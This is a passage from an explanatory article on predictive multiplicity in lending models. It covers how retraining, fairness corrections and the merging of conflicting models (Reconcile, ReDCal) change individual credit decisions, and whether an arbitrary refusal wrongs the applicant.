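|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 17% | 16% |
| Random forest | 22% | 6% |
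| Decision tree | 23% | 3% |

A lender using one decision tree would refuse 23% of these applicants, but only 3% would be refused by nearly all of the trees. Most of the others it refused could have been approved if the training sample had been slightly different. Under logistic regression, nearly every refusal was stable.

The likely reason is that trees, unless the developer limits their growth, keep splitting until they fit almost every training record. On the criminal-records data, Cooper and colleagues' random forests classified roughly 95% of their training cases correctly, compared with a little over 70% for logistic regression. If a tree gives an applicant the outcome of the single most similar past application, and lenders approved 80% of applications like this one, two such trees grown on fresh data would agree about the applicant with probability 1 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.68, however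 many records each had. More data would supply a closer match, but each tree would still copy a single outcome. Agreement would stay below the 0.75 line for anyone whose chance of approval lies between about 15% and 85%. Real trees in a bootstrap experiment share many training records, so they agree somewhat more than this.

Random forests left a larger share of applicants unsettled in some groups than in others. In New York the shares were 36% of non-white applicants and 29% of white applicants, and in Texas they were 32% of Hispanic applicants and 26% of non-Hispanic applicants. Logistic regression showed almost no such gaps.

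### Thirteen million loans with known outcomes

Unlike the mortgage applications, data from Fannie Mae, a US company that buys mortgages from lenders, record repayment. In *Observational Multiplicity*, George, Needell and Ustun (2025) used 13,026,081 of its records from 2020 to mid-2024. They trained boosted trees on 22 variables known before the loan to predict whether a borrower would fall 30 days behind on payments.

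They were interested in a source of chance that the bootstrap covers only indirectly. A borrower with an 80% chance of paying on time either pays or doesn't, and the data record one of these outcomes. If the same people could live through the same years again, some of the labels would come out differently and so would the model. Nobody can rerun history, so George and colleagues imitate it:

1. Train a model on the recorded outcomes and note the probability it gives each borrower.
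2. Draw a new outcome for every borrower at random, using those probabilities.
3. Retrain on the new outcomes and record each borrower's new probability.
4. Repeat many times, and measure how much each person's probability varies. George and colleagues call this variance "regret".

For logistic regression they prove how big the variance should be. In the simplest case, where a group of n people have identical features and share nothing with anyone else, it is about

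variance = p(1 − p) / n

where p is the group's probability. With p = 0.1, a group of 100 people has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and a group of 10,000 has 0.3 points. The variance is larger for probabilities near one half and for people with few others like them.

On the Fannie Mae loans, 98% of borrowers had a variance below 0.0001, a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. The highest variance was 0.022, a standard deviation of about 15 points. The remaining 2% would be about 260,000 loans. Borrowers who had fallen behind were more likely to have a high variance.

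This is mostly reassuring for a lender with a lot of data. But a change of one percentage point can matter when the risks are small. A lender that refuses anyone above a 3% risk could approve or refuse a borrower whose estimate moves between 2.5% and 3.5%. George and colleagues measured movement in probabilities and applied no threshold, so their figures don't give the share of people whose decision would change. The method also relies on the first model. If that model is confidently wrong about someone, the redrawn outcomes will nearly always be the same, and the prediction will look stable. The data also include only loans that a lender had approved.

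A lender's own records would be the best test, but the closest study did not measure how often models disagreed about individual applicants. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared different kinds of model on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, with a 12-month default rate of 15.2%. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network 0.792. A disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic group received favourable decisions at 67% of the rate for other applicants under logistic regression and at 58% under the neural network. If, for illustration, both models approved 80% of the other applicants, they would approve about 54% and 46% of this group and so disagree about at least 7% of it. But the neural network was clearly more accurate, so a lender would have had a reason to prefer it.

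Alcarva's figures also suggest that recalibration would have mattered here. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The logistic regression scored 0.162, while giving every applicant the same 15.2% risk would score 0.129. Unless the test set had unusually many defaulters, the model's probabilities were badly off, and Cavus found that recalibration reduces conflict in such cases.

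### What more data settles

Disagreement caused by random variation in the training sample shrinks with more data, at least for simple models. The random error in a logistic regression's scores falls roughly with the square root of the number of records, and so does the share of people close enough to the threshold for that error to change their decision. Scaling the 21% unsettled on German Credit by this rule gives about 3% for the Taiwanese data, 1.1% for New York and 0.7% for Texas. Cooper and colleagues found about 2%, 2% and 1%. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the instability on German Credit comes from its small size.

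Applicants with unusual characteristics benefit less from more data. In another experiment, George and colleagues took the features of 41,188 customers from a bank's marketing records and generated their outcomes from a known model. Three groups, of 14, 16 and 80 people, each shared one rare value of a variable and behaved unlike everyone else. The least stable predictions were for people like these, and the estimation method usually understated how unstable those predictions were. A lender with a million records can have the same problem with the few applicants in a rare occupation.

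*Data as a Lever* (2025) finds that how developers acquire data and fill in missing values before training changes how much equally good models disagree. Two lenders that start from the same applications but fill in missing values differently could therefore end up with conflicting models.

The choice between kinds of model also still matters in the Texas mortgage data. Averaged over the 101 retrained models, logistic regression misclassified 17.5% of Hispanic applicants and random forests 17.3%. But logistic regression approved 64.7% of them and random forests 70.6%, so the two kinds must disagree, on average, about at least 5.9% of Hispanic applicants, or one in 17. The retrained logistic regressions already agreed with each other on nearly every applicant, so more applications of the same sort would probably not bring their decisions much closer to those of the forests.

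## Imposing group fairness on models trained on Adult

Random forests and logistic regressions had almost the same error rate for Hispanic mortgage applicants in Texas, but the forests approved more of them. A lender that wants to approve more Hispanic applicants therefore has a reason to choose the forests. Black and colleagues base their hopeful view of multiplicity on choices like this one. If many models are about equally accurate, a developer can pick one with smaller gaps between groups without giving up accuracy. A developer who selects on accuracy alone is unlikely to find that model by chance.

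Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) found in *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness* that methods for closing gaps between groups can make individual predictions depend more on the random seed, even when accuracy and group fairness measures look good.

### Measuring a gap between groups

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans, and 60 people in group A and 40 in group B would repay. Two models treat group A identically but differ on group B.

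| | Group A, both models | Group B, model 1 | Group B, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, of those who would repay | 54 of 60 (90%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Approved, of those who would default | 8 of 40 (20%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Approved overall | 62% | 38% | 46% |
| Correct decisions | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Statistical parity requires equal approval rates. Model 1 misses it by 24 percentage points and model 2 by 16. Equalised odds requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups, and that people who would default do too. Long and colleagues measure how far a model falls short of this by averaging the two gaps:

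mean equalised odds gap = ½ × (gap among those who would repay + gap among those who would default)

This is 10 points for model 1 and 1.7 for model 2. Overall accuracy equality requires only that the model be right equally often in each group, and both models meet it. The measures can conflict even for a perfect model. Such a model would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B, which satisfies equalised odds but misses statistical parity by 20 points.

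Model 2 is the kind of alternative that Black and colleagues have in mind, since it has smaller gaps and the same accuracy. A lender might still object, because model 2 approves 18 of the 100 people who would default, while model 1 approves 14. If a bad loan costs five times as much as a missed good one, as in German Credit, model 2's errors cost 100 units and model 1's cost 84. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) therefore requires an alternative to wrongly refuse no larger a share of good customers than the lender's current model does, and to wrongly approve no larger a share of bad ones. Model 2 does not meet the second requirement.

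### How much the gap varies among good models

Gillis and colleagues search all linear models that meet their condition for the one with the smallest gap between groups, such as the gap in wrongful refusals. The search either returns a fairer model or proves that no fairer linear model meets the condition. Approximate methods are faster, but when they find no fairer model, one may still exist. On consumer finance data, Gillis and colleagues found fairer alternatives across prediction tasks, even under their strict condition. Their proofs cover only linear models, so a fairer forest or neural network might still exist when no fairer linear model does.

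Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, measured how small the gap between groups can get on German Credit and Adult. They treat any list of yes/no decisions for the people in the data as a model, including lists that no training method would produce. They first estimate each person's probability p of a positive outcome and choose the most accurate decision for each person. Reversing one person's decision reduces the expected number of correct decisions by |2p − 1|, which is 0.1 for someone with p = 0.55 and 0.8 for someone with p = 0.9. To close a gap in approval rates with the least loss of accuracy, they reverse the decisions of people near 0.5, approving some in the group with the lower rate and refusing some in the other.

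On German Credit, this closed the gap between men and women and lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, or about four fewer correct decisions per 1,000. It changed the decision for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men. These percentages match 36 of 310 people and 23 of 690. The old code table gives the same 310 to 690 split, so some of the people counted as women are probably single men. The method makes only changes that narrow the gap, so all 36 changed decisions in the smaller group became approvals and all 23 in the larger group became rejections.

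On Adult, closing the gap lowered accuracy by slightly more than two percentage points, or over 900 correct predictions among 46,443 people. Far fewer women than men in the data earned more than $50,000, so equal rates of predicted high income require many predictions that are probably wrong. This loss is hard to call negligible, since the two models Black and colleagues use to illustrate "equivalent" accuracy differ by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. But it may be acceptable in practice. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study, reports that some lenders build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one within 1–2% of the best performance.

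Dai and colleagues also drew models at random from those within the margin, to imitate a developer who ignores fairness. These models had much larger gaps than the fairest one. On German Credit with a margin of two points, taking the fairest of 40 random models would cut the gap by about 46%, while the direct search removed it entirely at a much smaller margin. The direct search uses each person's group to make the decision, and lawyers disagree about when that is allowed.

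The random models reversed 12% of decisions on German Credit and 7% on Adult. For large data sets, Dai and colleagues prove that the share of these models that reverse a given person's decision is about

1 / (1 + e^(C × |2p − 1|))

where C depends on the data and shrinks as the margin grows. At a margin of two points on German Credit, C is about 6.4. Someone with p = 0.55 would then get the opposite decision from about 35% of the models, someone with p = 0.7 from 7%, and someone with p = 0.9 from fewer than 1%. A lender that allows a wider margin in order to find fairer models therefore also admits models that reverse clearer cases. Models that a lender could actually train may reverse different people's decisions, because the formula covers every possible list.

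### Whether a smaller gap holds for new applicants

Once everyone's outcome is known, it is easy to write down a list of decisions that makes as many errors as the lender's model but spreads them more evenly between groups. A lender has to choose a model before it knows the outcomes, and it sees only the gap between groups measured on a test set.

The measured gap in approval rates between men and women also depends on who happens to be in the test set, in addition to the randomness in training that Cooper and colleagues averaged away. This matters a lot when the test set is small. Suppose two models disagree about 20 of 200 German Credit borrowers, and these 20 include men and women in proportion to their numbers. Even if the models' true gaps were the same, their measured gaps would typically differ by about five percentage points. With the same rate of disagreement on Adult's 16,281 test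 cases, they would differ by about half a point. A lender that picks the model with the smallest measured gap out of many will often pick one whose gap was small partly by chance, and should expect a larger gap in use.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, give a rule for when a lender can reasonably stop retraining. It compares the cost of training one more model with the value of the improvement that model is likely to bring. If models are independent draws from the same process, the next one has a 1 in 61 chance of beating the best of the first 60. On credit and housing data, each new model after about 60 narrowed the gap by only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than ten. The rule applies to repeating one training procedure, and a lender might gain more by collecting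 other variables or trying another kind of model.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, find mathematical and computational limits on searches for fairer models but call these limits "weak" in a formal sense. They conclude that a definition of a fairer alternative can't be purely quantitative and has to include a standard of reasonableness. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that lenders have a legal duty to search, a question that belongs with the law on lending.

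Singh and Castillo offer some evidence, from criminal justice rather than credit, that fairer models can keep their advantage on later cases. They used records of people released from Catalan prisons up to 2018 to search for models with small gaps in error rates, then tested those models on people released in 2019. The new models were more accurate than the existing tool and had smaller gaps. But they had 17 times as much data as the existing tool, so some of the improvement probably came from the data rather than the search.

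### How closing a gap can make predictions less consistent

A fairness requirement can increase disagreement between models even though it rules some of them out, as Long and colleagues show with a simple example. A lender approves everyone above a cut-off on one variable. The cut-off with the fewest errors is 0, and it has a mean equalised odds gap of 0.15. If the lender allows a gap of at most 0.10, it has to move the cut-off up or down. The best allowed cut-off below 0 and the best one above it are equally accurate and equally fair, so there are now two best models where there was one. The lender would approve applicants between the two cut-offs under the lower one and refuse them under the higher one. Real data would rarely produce an exact tie, but with a near tie, a small change in training can determine which side the model ends up on.

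Group measures can't detect this arbitrariness because they depend on how many errors a model makes in each group, not on which applicants it gets wrong. For example, if ten models are each wrong about a different tenth of group A and a different tenth of group B, every model is 90% accurate for both groups and so satisfies overall accuracy equality. But for every applicant, one of the models disagrees with the other nine. Long and colleagues prove that similar sets of models exist for statistical parity.

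Long and colleagues trained random forests, boosted trees and logistic regressions with ten random seeds each, then applied several standard fairness methods to every model. One method, reduction, retrains the model repeatedly with different penalties for errors and returns a random mixture of the results. Another, reject-option classification, changes decisions only for people near the threshold, in favour of the disadvantaged group and against the other. The researchers grouped the resulting models by accuracy and mean equalised odds gap so that they compared only models that were similar on both. For each person, they calculated the standard deviation of the scores across seeds.

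On Brazilian exam records, the methods cut the gap from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. But the scores of about half of the students varied much more across seeds. On US high-school records, the original forests mostly agreed with one another. After correction, predictions were consistent for about half of the students and close to a coin flip for 20%.

On Adult, Long and colleagues used sex as the group. The corrected models again varied more than the originals, and the standard deviation reached 0.5 for the worst-affected people. If ten models give only scores of 0 or 1, a 6–4 split has a standard deviation of 0.52 and a 7–3 split has 0.48, so the seed largely decided these people's predictions. Long and colleagues show the Adult results only as plots and don't state what share of people were affected. The results are therefore good evidence that fairness methods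 can make predictions on Adult depend largely on the seed, but weak evidence of how often this happens.

Part of the increase comes from how variation is measured. Many corrected models give scores close to 0 or 1, while the originals also give scores in between. Someone whose original scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.51 already got conflicting decisions, but the standard deviation was tiny. Rounding those scores to 0 and 1 raises it to about 0.5 without changing any decision. Long and colleagues rounded the original models' scores too and found that this explained only some of the increase. In the high-school data, many students whose rounded original scores did not vary had scores that varied after correction, typically with a standard deviation of about 0.15. This is modest, since one model in ten deciding differently from the rest gives 0.32.

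The effect also depends on the method. On the Brazilian data, one method produced models that agreed on about 90% of the students. With the reduction method, models varied about as much under a loose fairness limit as under a strict one, so a lender would not avoid the problem by closing only half of the gap. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) reports a similar effect on the corrected version of German Credit, where its models disagreed more after a change of thresholds made them equally accurate for each group. That result comes from the training records, so it may not hold for new borrowers.

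### Averaging the fair models

Long and colleagues' remedy is to train several fair models with different seeds and average their scores. With m models in each average, they prove that the chance of two such averages differing by v or more for a given person is at most

4 × e^(−v² × m / 2)

By this formula, keeping the difference below 0.1 with 95% probability would take almost 900 models. In practice, averages of only 30 models on the Brazilian data and 17 on the high-school data varied no more than the original forests did. The mean equalised odds gap stayed low, at 0.04 on one data set and 0.06 on the other, although an average of fair models is not guaranteed to be fair.

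Averaging models can stabilize an applicant's score without stabilizing the decision. Suppose 52% of the fair models would approve an applicant and each gives a score of 0 or 1. Averages of 30 models would have a standard deviation of only 0.09 around 0.52, but about a third of them would still fall below 0.5, and the applicant would be refused. Long and colleagues' guarantee for decisions assumes that few averages land near the threshold, which is false for applicants on whom the models are closely split.

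### Choosing by a rule or by lottery

Some methods close the gap between groups by choosing between models at random. Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi (2021), in *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination*, argue that a developer should equalise errors only where good models disagree, and leave other decisions unchanged. In their example, two classifiers are each 80% accurate and disagree about 29% of people. The gap in false positive rates between the groups is 32 points in one direction for the first classifier and 25 points in the other direction for the second. Using the first for a random 44% of decisions and the second for the rest cancels the gaps on average and keeps accuracy at 80%. A standard fairness method reached only 68% because it also changed decisions in clear cases.

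The trade-off is that 29% of people face a decision very close to a coin flip, with a disagreement of 0.99. Ali and colleagues see this as an advantage, since most of these people now have some chance of a good outcome. Gillis and colleagues think it rules the approach out for lending, because a refused applicant could reapply until the answer changed.

Black and colleagues distinguish a random choice, which someone deliberately leaves to chance, from an arbitrary one, which nobody considered. By that standard the lottery is not arbitrary, but it is arbitrary in the sense used for the experiments on Adult, because it decides a person's result by something other than a fact about that person.

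A lender can often reach the same target without a lottery. In the invented example, model 1 approves 38 people in group B. Suppose the lender wants to approve 46. If it drew eight of the 62 refused applicants at random, each would have a 13% chance of approval, and disagreement would be 0.45 for all 62. If it instead approved the eight with the highest scores, repeating the procedure with the same scores would always approve the same people, and the lender could tell the others why it refused them. The direct search that Dai and colleagues used works this way, though its use of group membership raises the same legal question.

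The two lessons are compatible. Black and colleagues are right that a developer can often choose a model with smaller gaps, sometimes with almost no loss of accuracy, and Long and colleagues are right that a small gap does not show how stable each person's decision is. The conflict arises when a developer relies on chance to reach the target, or stops checking once the group measures look good. A stated rule removes the random choice but not the instability in the scores, since retraining can change which eight people rank highest. A lender can measure the remaining instability by repeating the whole process, including the search for a fairer model, with new seeds and new samples, and counting how many applicants get a different answer.

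## Merging conflicting models on Adult and German Credit

When a lender's models disagree about an applicant, the lender can take a vote among them or abstain, but neither changes the models. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, propose using the disagreement to correct them. A lender can't observe one borrower's probability of repaying, only whether the borrower repays. But if two models predict very different average repayment rates for a large group, at least one of them must be wrong, and the lender can check both against the share of the group that repaid.

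### Correcting one model at a time

The Reconcile procedure needs two models, some records that neither model was trained on, and two settings. The first setting, ε (epsilon), is how far apart two scores must be to count as a serious conflict. It is separate from the margin that defines the set of good models and from the privacy parameter. The second, α (alpha), is the largest share of people for whom the lender will tolerate such a conflict.

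1. Find everyone whose two scores are more than ε apart. Stop if they make up less than a share α of the people.
2. Split them into those who score higher under model A and those who score higher under model B.
3. In each group, compare each model's average score with the share who repaid.
4. For each of these four comparisons, multiply the group's share of all people by the square of the model's error. Pick the largest result.
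5. Shift that model's scores for everyone in that group by the amount of the error, and go back to step 1.

In an invented example, a lender has 200 fresh records and sets ε to 0.2 and α to 0.05. The models' scores differ by more than 0.2 for 50 borrowers.

| | A scores higher | B scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 30 | 20 |
| Average score from A | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Average score from B | 0.45 | 0.70 |
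| Repaid | 21 (0.70) | 11 (0.55) |
| Share × error², model A | 0.00038 | 0.00225 |
| Share × error², model B | 0.00938 | 0.00225 |

Model B's error on the 30 borrowers is the most serious, so the lender adds 0.25 to B's score for each of them. A borrower with 0.70 from A and 0.48 from B now gets 0.73 from B, which settles the conflict. Another borrower, with 0.90 from A and 0.40 from B, now gets 0.65 from B. These scores are still too far apart, so this borrower goes into the next round.

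### Why the rounds must end

Each correction lowers the model's Brier score, its average squared error, by exactly the quantity in step 4, as measured on the fresh records. Here that is about 0.0094. Roth and colleagues show that this quantity can't be tiny. As long as a share α of people have a serious conflict, one of the two groups contains at least α/2 of all people. The models' average scores in that group are more than ε apart, so one of them is off by at least ε/2. The improvement is therefore at least α/2 × (ε/2)², or αε²/8. Rounding the corrections, which the proof needs, can use up half of that. Since a Brier score can't fall below zero,

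rounds ≤ (Brier score of A + Brier score of B) × 16 / (α × ε²)

With Brier scores of 0.17 each, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.2, the limit is 0.34 × 16 / 0.002 = 2,720 rounds.

Roth and colleagues conclude that if two equally accurate models differ widely about many people, at least one of them can be improved. They attribute predictive multiplicity to insisting on one kind of model. A logistic regression with a list of corrections is no longer a logistic regression, and it is more awkward to use because the lender has to run both original models on every new applicant to see which corrections apply.

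The claim is that merging makes models agree, not that it makes them correct. If it rains on half of all days, we cannot tell from any record of past weather whether each day had a 50% chance of rain or the rainy days were fixed at the start. Two forecasters can therefore agree on 50% and both be missing something.

### Tests on five data sets

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran the procedure 4,517 times on Adult, German Credit, the COMPAS criminal records, crime rates in US communities, and recent census data from Florida. They used 60% of each data set to train models, 20% for the corrections and 20% for testing. For German Credit, the corrections and the test had 200 borrowers each.

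They made the pairs of models in three ways: by training two different kinds on the same records, one kind on separate parts of the records, or one kind on separate sets of variables. The models were decision trees, nearest-neighbour models and regressions. A pair qualified if its Brier scores were within 0.05 of each other and the two models' scores differed by more than 0.2 for at least 5% of people.

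Reconcile finished in one to seven rounds, compared with an average theoretical limit of about 2,818. In nearly every run, the share of people whose scores differed by more than 0.2 between models fell to zero. The lowest, median and highest Brier scores all fell on every data set. Behzad and colleagues describe the merged models as in complete agreement, but they count only gaps above 0.2 as disagreement. They show the results for Adult and German Credit only as plots.

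Some of the models were also poor before merging. Giving every German Credit borrower a 0.7 chance of repaying has a Brier score of 0.21, so a useful model at 0.17 could be paired with one at 0.22 that is worse than this constant prediction. The largest theoretical limit in the experiments was 5,256 rounds, which implies an average Brier score of about 0.33 for that pair, while giving everyone a 0.5 would score 0.25. The likely cause is decision trees that give only scores of 0 or 1, which aren't hard to improve on.

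### Merging compared with voting and averaging

To merge more than two models, Behzad and colleagues reconcile two of them, keep one of the results, reconcile it with another model, and so on. The final Brier score was on average 0.032 lower than that of a majority vote. It was 0.012 lower than the score from picking a model at random, either for each person or once for everybody.

The comparison with voting is less impressive than it looks, because a majority vote gives a 0 or a 1 and the Brier score penalizes that. For someone with a 70% chance of repaying, a score of 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.21 and a score of 1 has 0.30, though both lead to approval at a threshold of 0.5. That would explain why the vote did worse than a random pick. Behzad and colleagues also say that they admitted only models with an accuracy between 65% and 70%. Always guessing the more common outcome is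 70% accurate on German Credit and 76% on Adult, so on those data sets the rule as stated keeps only models that are no better than that guess.

They compared merging with averaging only on the crime rates, where averaging did clearly better, with a mean squared error 0.13 lower. Averaging is a serious alternative for a lender with few records. When two scores for one person are g apart, the squared error of their average is g²/4 less than the average of their two squared errors, whatever the outcome. In the invented example, averaging A and B would give an expected squared error at least 0.0056 lower than choosing between them at random, without using any of the 200 fresh records.

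Merging did hold up better against bad models. When Behzad and colleagues replaced good models with random guessers, two or three replacements made the vote inaccurate, while the merged model stayed accurate until no good model was left. Their proof supports this much less strongly than the experiment does. It allows the merged model's Brier score to exceed that of the better starting model by up to 4ε + 3α, which is 0.95 at their settings, and the maximum possible score is 1.

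Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, started from better models and did compare merging with averaging on Adult. They trained a large pool and kept the 25 models with the lowest Brier scores on validation records. Their merging method, pairwise reconciliation, starts with the two models that differ most. It moves the worse model partly towards the recorded outcomes and partly towards the average of all 25, and keeps a change only if it lowers the error. They also tried local patching, which corrects a model whose predictions are consistently too high or too low for the people most similar to an applicant, and outlier correction, which changes the recorded outcomes of people whom the good models confidently get wrong and then retrains.

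| Method on Adult | Accuracy, relative to averaging | Rate of scores more than 0.05 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise reconciliation | +0.28% | −99.67% |
| Local patching | −0.49% | −39.95% |
| Outlier correction and reconciliation | +0.32% | −67.20% |
| All three | +0.25% | −98.77% |
| Best single model | +0.37% | no change |

On Adult, pairwise reconciliation removed nearly all the conflicts, by a much stricter standard than the 0.2 that Behzad and colleagues used. Accuracy rose by about a quarter of a percentage point, and using the best single model did slightly better, so the reason to merge is to make the models agree. The result is good evidence that 25 decent models can be brought close together without losing accuracy when there are thousands of records. Haghighat and colleagues did not test German Credit.

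Outlier correction would be hard to defend in lending. It would relabel a borrower who repaid as a defaulter if the models had confidently predicted a default. The models might then agree more, partly because the lender had removed evidence that their predictions were wrong for similar borrowers.

### Whether 200 borrowers can settle a conflict

It is easy to make two models agree on a small data set, since any shift that brings their scores together will do, but shifting the scores in the right direction takes more data. Roth and colleagues estimate that this requires on the order of 1/(α³ε²) fresh records, which is 200,000 at α = 0.05 and ε = 0.2, before constants. By their full formula, a 95% guarantee that at most 10% of new applicants have a serious conflict takes more than 50 million. These are worst-case figures, and the experiments took only a handful of rounds, which suggests that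 the real requirement is far lower. Still, German Credit provides only 200 fresh records. A conflict over 5% of them involves ten borrowers, and a correction could rest on as few as five, whose repayment rate typically varies by about 20 percentage points through chance alone. On Adult, the equivalent group has at least 240 people, and chance moves the rate by about three points.

A correction based on a lucky sample can make the model worse for new applicants. If d is the model's real error for a group and e is the mistake in measuring it, then

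improvement for new applicants = group's share × (d² − e²)

If 60% of borrowers like the 30 in the example repay in the long run, Model B's real error is 0.15, which is 0.10 lower than its error in the sample. The improvement for new applicants is 0.15 × (0.0225 − 0.01) = 0.0019, a fifth of the improvement the lender measured.

Who gets the loan can also depend on the sample. If the true repayment rate is 60%, there is about an 18% chance that 21 or more of the 30 borrowers repay, and about the same chance that 15 or fewer do. With 21, the lender raises B's scores, and the applicant who had 0.70 and 0.48 ends up with 0.70 and 0.73. With 15, it lowers A's scores by 0.25, and the same applicant ends up with 0.45 and 0.48. At a threshold of 0.5, both models approve this applicant in the first case and refuse in the second. In each case the models agree and are more accurate than before, but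 the decision depends on which 30 borrowers were in the sample, so merging has only moved the arbitrariness from the choice of model to the choice of records. Recalibration backfired on German Credit for much the same reason.

### Whether different starting points lead to the same answer

The order of merging matters too. On Adult, Behzad and colleagues got a final Brier score of 0.155 with one order and 0.146 with another. Both scores are for the same people, so some people's predictions must have depended on the order. Haghighat and colleagues replace the random order with a rule, but their result still depends on which 25 models they start with. An applicant would care how many people would get a different answer if a developer drew a new sample, retrained the models and merged them again, but neither study reports this.

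The guarantee covers only models that go through the procedure together. If A and B make the same mistake about a group, their predictions don't conflict there, so Reconcile doesn't correct the mistake. A second lender that merges C and D may end up with quite different scores for the same people. Roth and colleagues would answer that the two lenders can then reconcile their merged models as well. They also describe a "contestable" model with its own set of fresh records. Anyone can challenge it by naming a group for which they think its average score is wrong, and the model changes if the records confirm the error. One set of records can be used for a very large number of challenges, but the number of records needed grows with 1/(α³ε⁶), which is 125 million at the settings used here.

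A lender that has been using model A also lacks repayment records for most of the people it refused because of A's scores, so it often can't carry out step 3 for the group that B scores higher.

### Close scores and opposite decisions

With ε at 0.2, Reconcile counts scores of 0.41 and 0.59 as agreeing, though they lead to opposite decisions at a threshold of 0.5. The misclassification costs supplied with German Credit put the threshold at 0.83, where scores of 0.75 and 0.90 have the same problem. Reducing ε to 0.02 would help, but it would multiply both the limit on rounds and the amount of data required by 100.

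Merging can even make decisions worse. Du, Ngo and Wu (2024), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, construct a case with two equally common kinds of people. In lending terms, suppose the first kind never repay and the second always do. Model A scores them 0.40 and 0.20, and model B scores them 0.60 and 0.40. With ε at 0.1, the models conflict on everyone, and B always scores higher. Half of the people repay, which matches B's average of 0.50 but not A's average of 0.30, so Reconcile adds 0.20 to all of A's scores. The models now agree, and A's Brier score improves from 0.40 to 0.36. But A used to refuse everybody, which was right half the time, and now both models approve the people who never repay and refuse those who always do. Real models are rarely this bad, but the example shows that a more accurate average score for a group can go with worse decisions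 about its members.

Du and colleagues propose ReDCal, which finds people for whom the two models would lead to different actions. It corrects one model for that group and then recalibrates its scores so that the expected cost of each action is right. They prove that this leaves few conflicting actions and barely raises the cost of decisions. The lender has to state its costs in advance. In tests on photographs of objects and skin lesions, ReDCal reduced the cost of decisions more than Reconcile did, but improved the Brier score less. They did not test it on lending data.

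ReDCal also ignores conflicts where approval and rejection are nearly equal choices under both models. With a tolerance of 0.1 and equal costs, an applicant with scores of 0.46 and 0.54 doesn't count as a conflict. The lender loses little either way, but the choice of model decides whether the applicant gets the loan.

When the models still conflict about a person after merging, Roth and colleagues suggest sending the case to a panel of experts or using whichever score favours the person. They argue that this is practical for a lender because few such cases remain. That is true of people whose scores are more than ε apart, since α limits their number. But Reconcile does not limit how many people have scores that are close together and on opposite sides of the threshold, and a lender with many borderline applicants could have a lot of them.

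## Whether an arbitrary refusal wrongs the applicant

Voting, averaging and merging reduce the number of applicants whose result depends on the choice of model, but some usually remain. The invented applicant in the opening section, for example, got a loan under one model but not under another. Writers on the subject disagree about whether such a refusal wrongs the applicant or is only bad luck.

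### A refusal without a reason

Black and colleagues argue that multiplicity takes away the usual justification for a refusal. Lenders defend a model by saying that it is the most accurate one they could find, which is a good defence if no other model is equally accurate. If another model is just as accurate and would have approved the applicant, accuracy explains why the lender rejected less accurate models, but not why it chose this one over the other. The only remaining explanation is that the lender happened to train this one, which has nothing to do with the applicant.

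The problem can arise even when the rival models make identical decisions. Suppose a lender tells a refused applicant that an income $10,000 higher would have been enough. Another model that makes the same decisions might rely on something easier to change, such as a credit card balance. The applicant can fairly ask why the lender chose the model that makes a later approval harder.

Black and colleagues see signs of predictive multiplicity in US credit scores. They cite the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who reported a study of 500,000 files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three main credit bureaus. Citron and Pasquale took this as evidence of arbitrary scoring. These differences are evidence of predictive multiplicity only if the bureaus have similar information about each person, aim to predict the same thing and do it about equally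 well. Some of the gap may come from differences in the bureaus' records.

An applicant refused arbitrarily did not necessarily deserve the loan. Each of two equally accurate models is right about half of the people they disagree on, so many of those refused this way would have defaulted. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argues that nobody has a right to have a firm choose one model over an equally accurate one. Kim uses this to defend firms that switch to a model with smaller gaps between groups, since the people who lose out had no right to the old model. Black and colleagues accept this but add that accuracy doesn't require a particular prediction for anyone either. They object that the lender can't give a reason for the refusal, whether or not the refusal turns out to be correct.

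### Conflicts near the threshold

A lender might reply that these conflicts mostly involve borderline applicants, and that any cut-off is a little arbitrary. If the threshold is 0.5, someone at 0.51 gets a loan and someone at 0.49 doesn't, although they are almost equally likely to repay. Cut-offs are still widely accepted as legitimate.

But a cut-off and a choice of model are arbitrary in different ways. With a fixed model, the person at 0.49 has a slightly worse record than the person at 0.51, and the lender can say what the difference is. When two models conflict, one approves and the other refuses the same person on the same record. A borderline decision also matters much less to the lender than to the applicant. If a bad loan loses as much as a good one earns, the lender expects to gain only 4% of the profit on a good loan by lending to someone with a 52% chance of repaying, while an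 applicant who is refused loses the whole loan.

How well the reply works also depends on the kind of model. It works well for logistic regression, where retraining changed decisions only for people with scores close to the threshold and 99% of Texas mortgage applicants got a stable answer, but badly for neural networks, where leaving out one training record could flip even predictions with more than 90% confidence.

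This seems to conflict with Cavus's finding that models almost always agree when their confidence is above 0.9, but Cavus averaged the scores of many models. Someone who scores 0.95 under one network and 0.30 under several others has a middling average, so the case is borderline by that measure. A lender with a single network sees only one of these scores and can't tell that the case is doubtful without training other models.

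### What a lender owes the people it turns down

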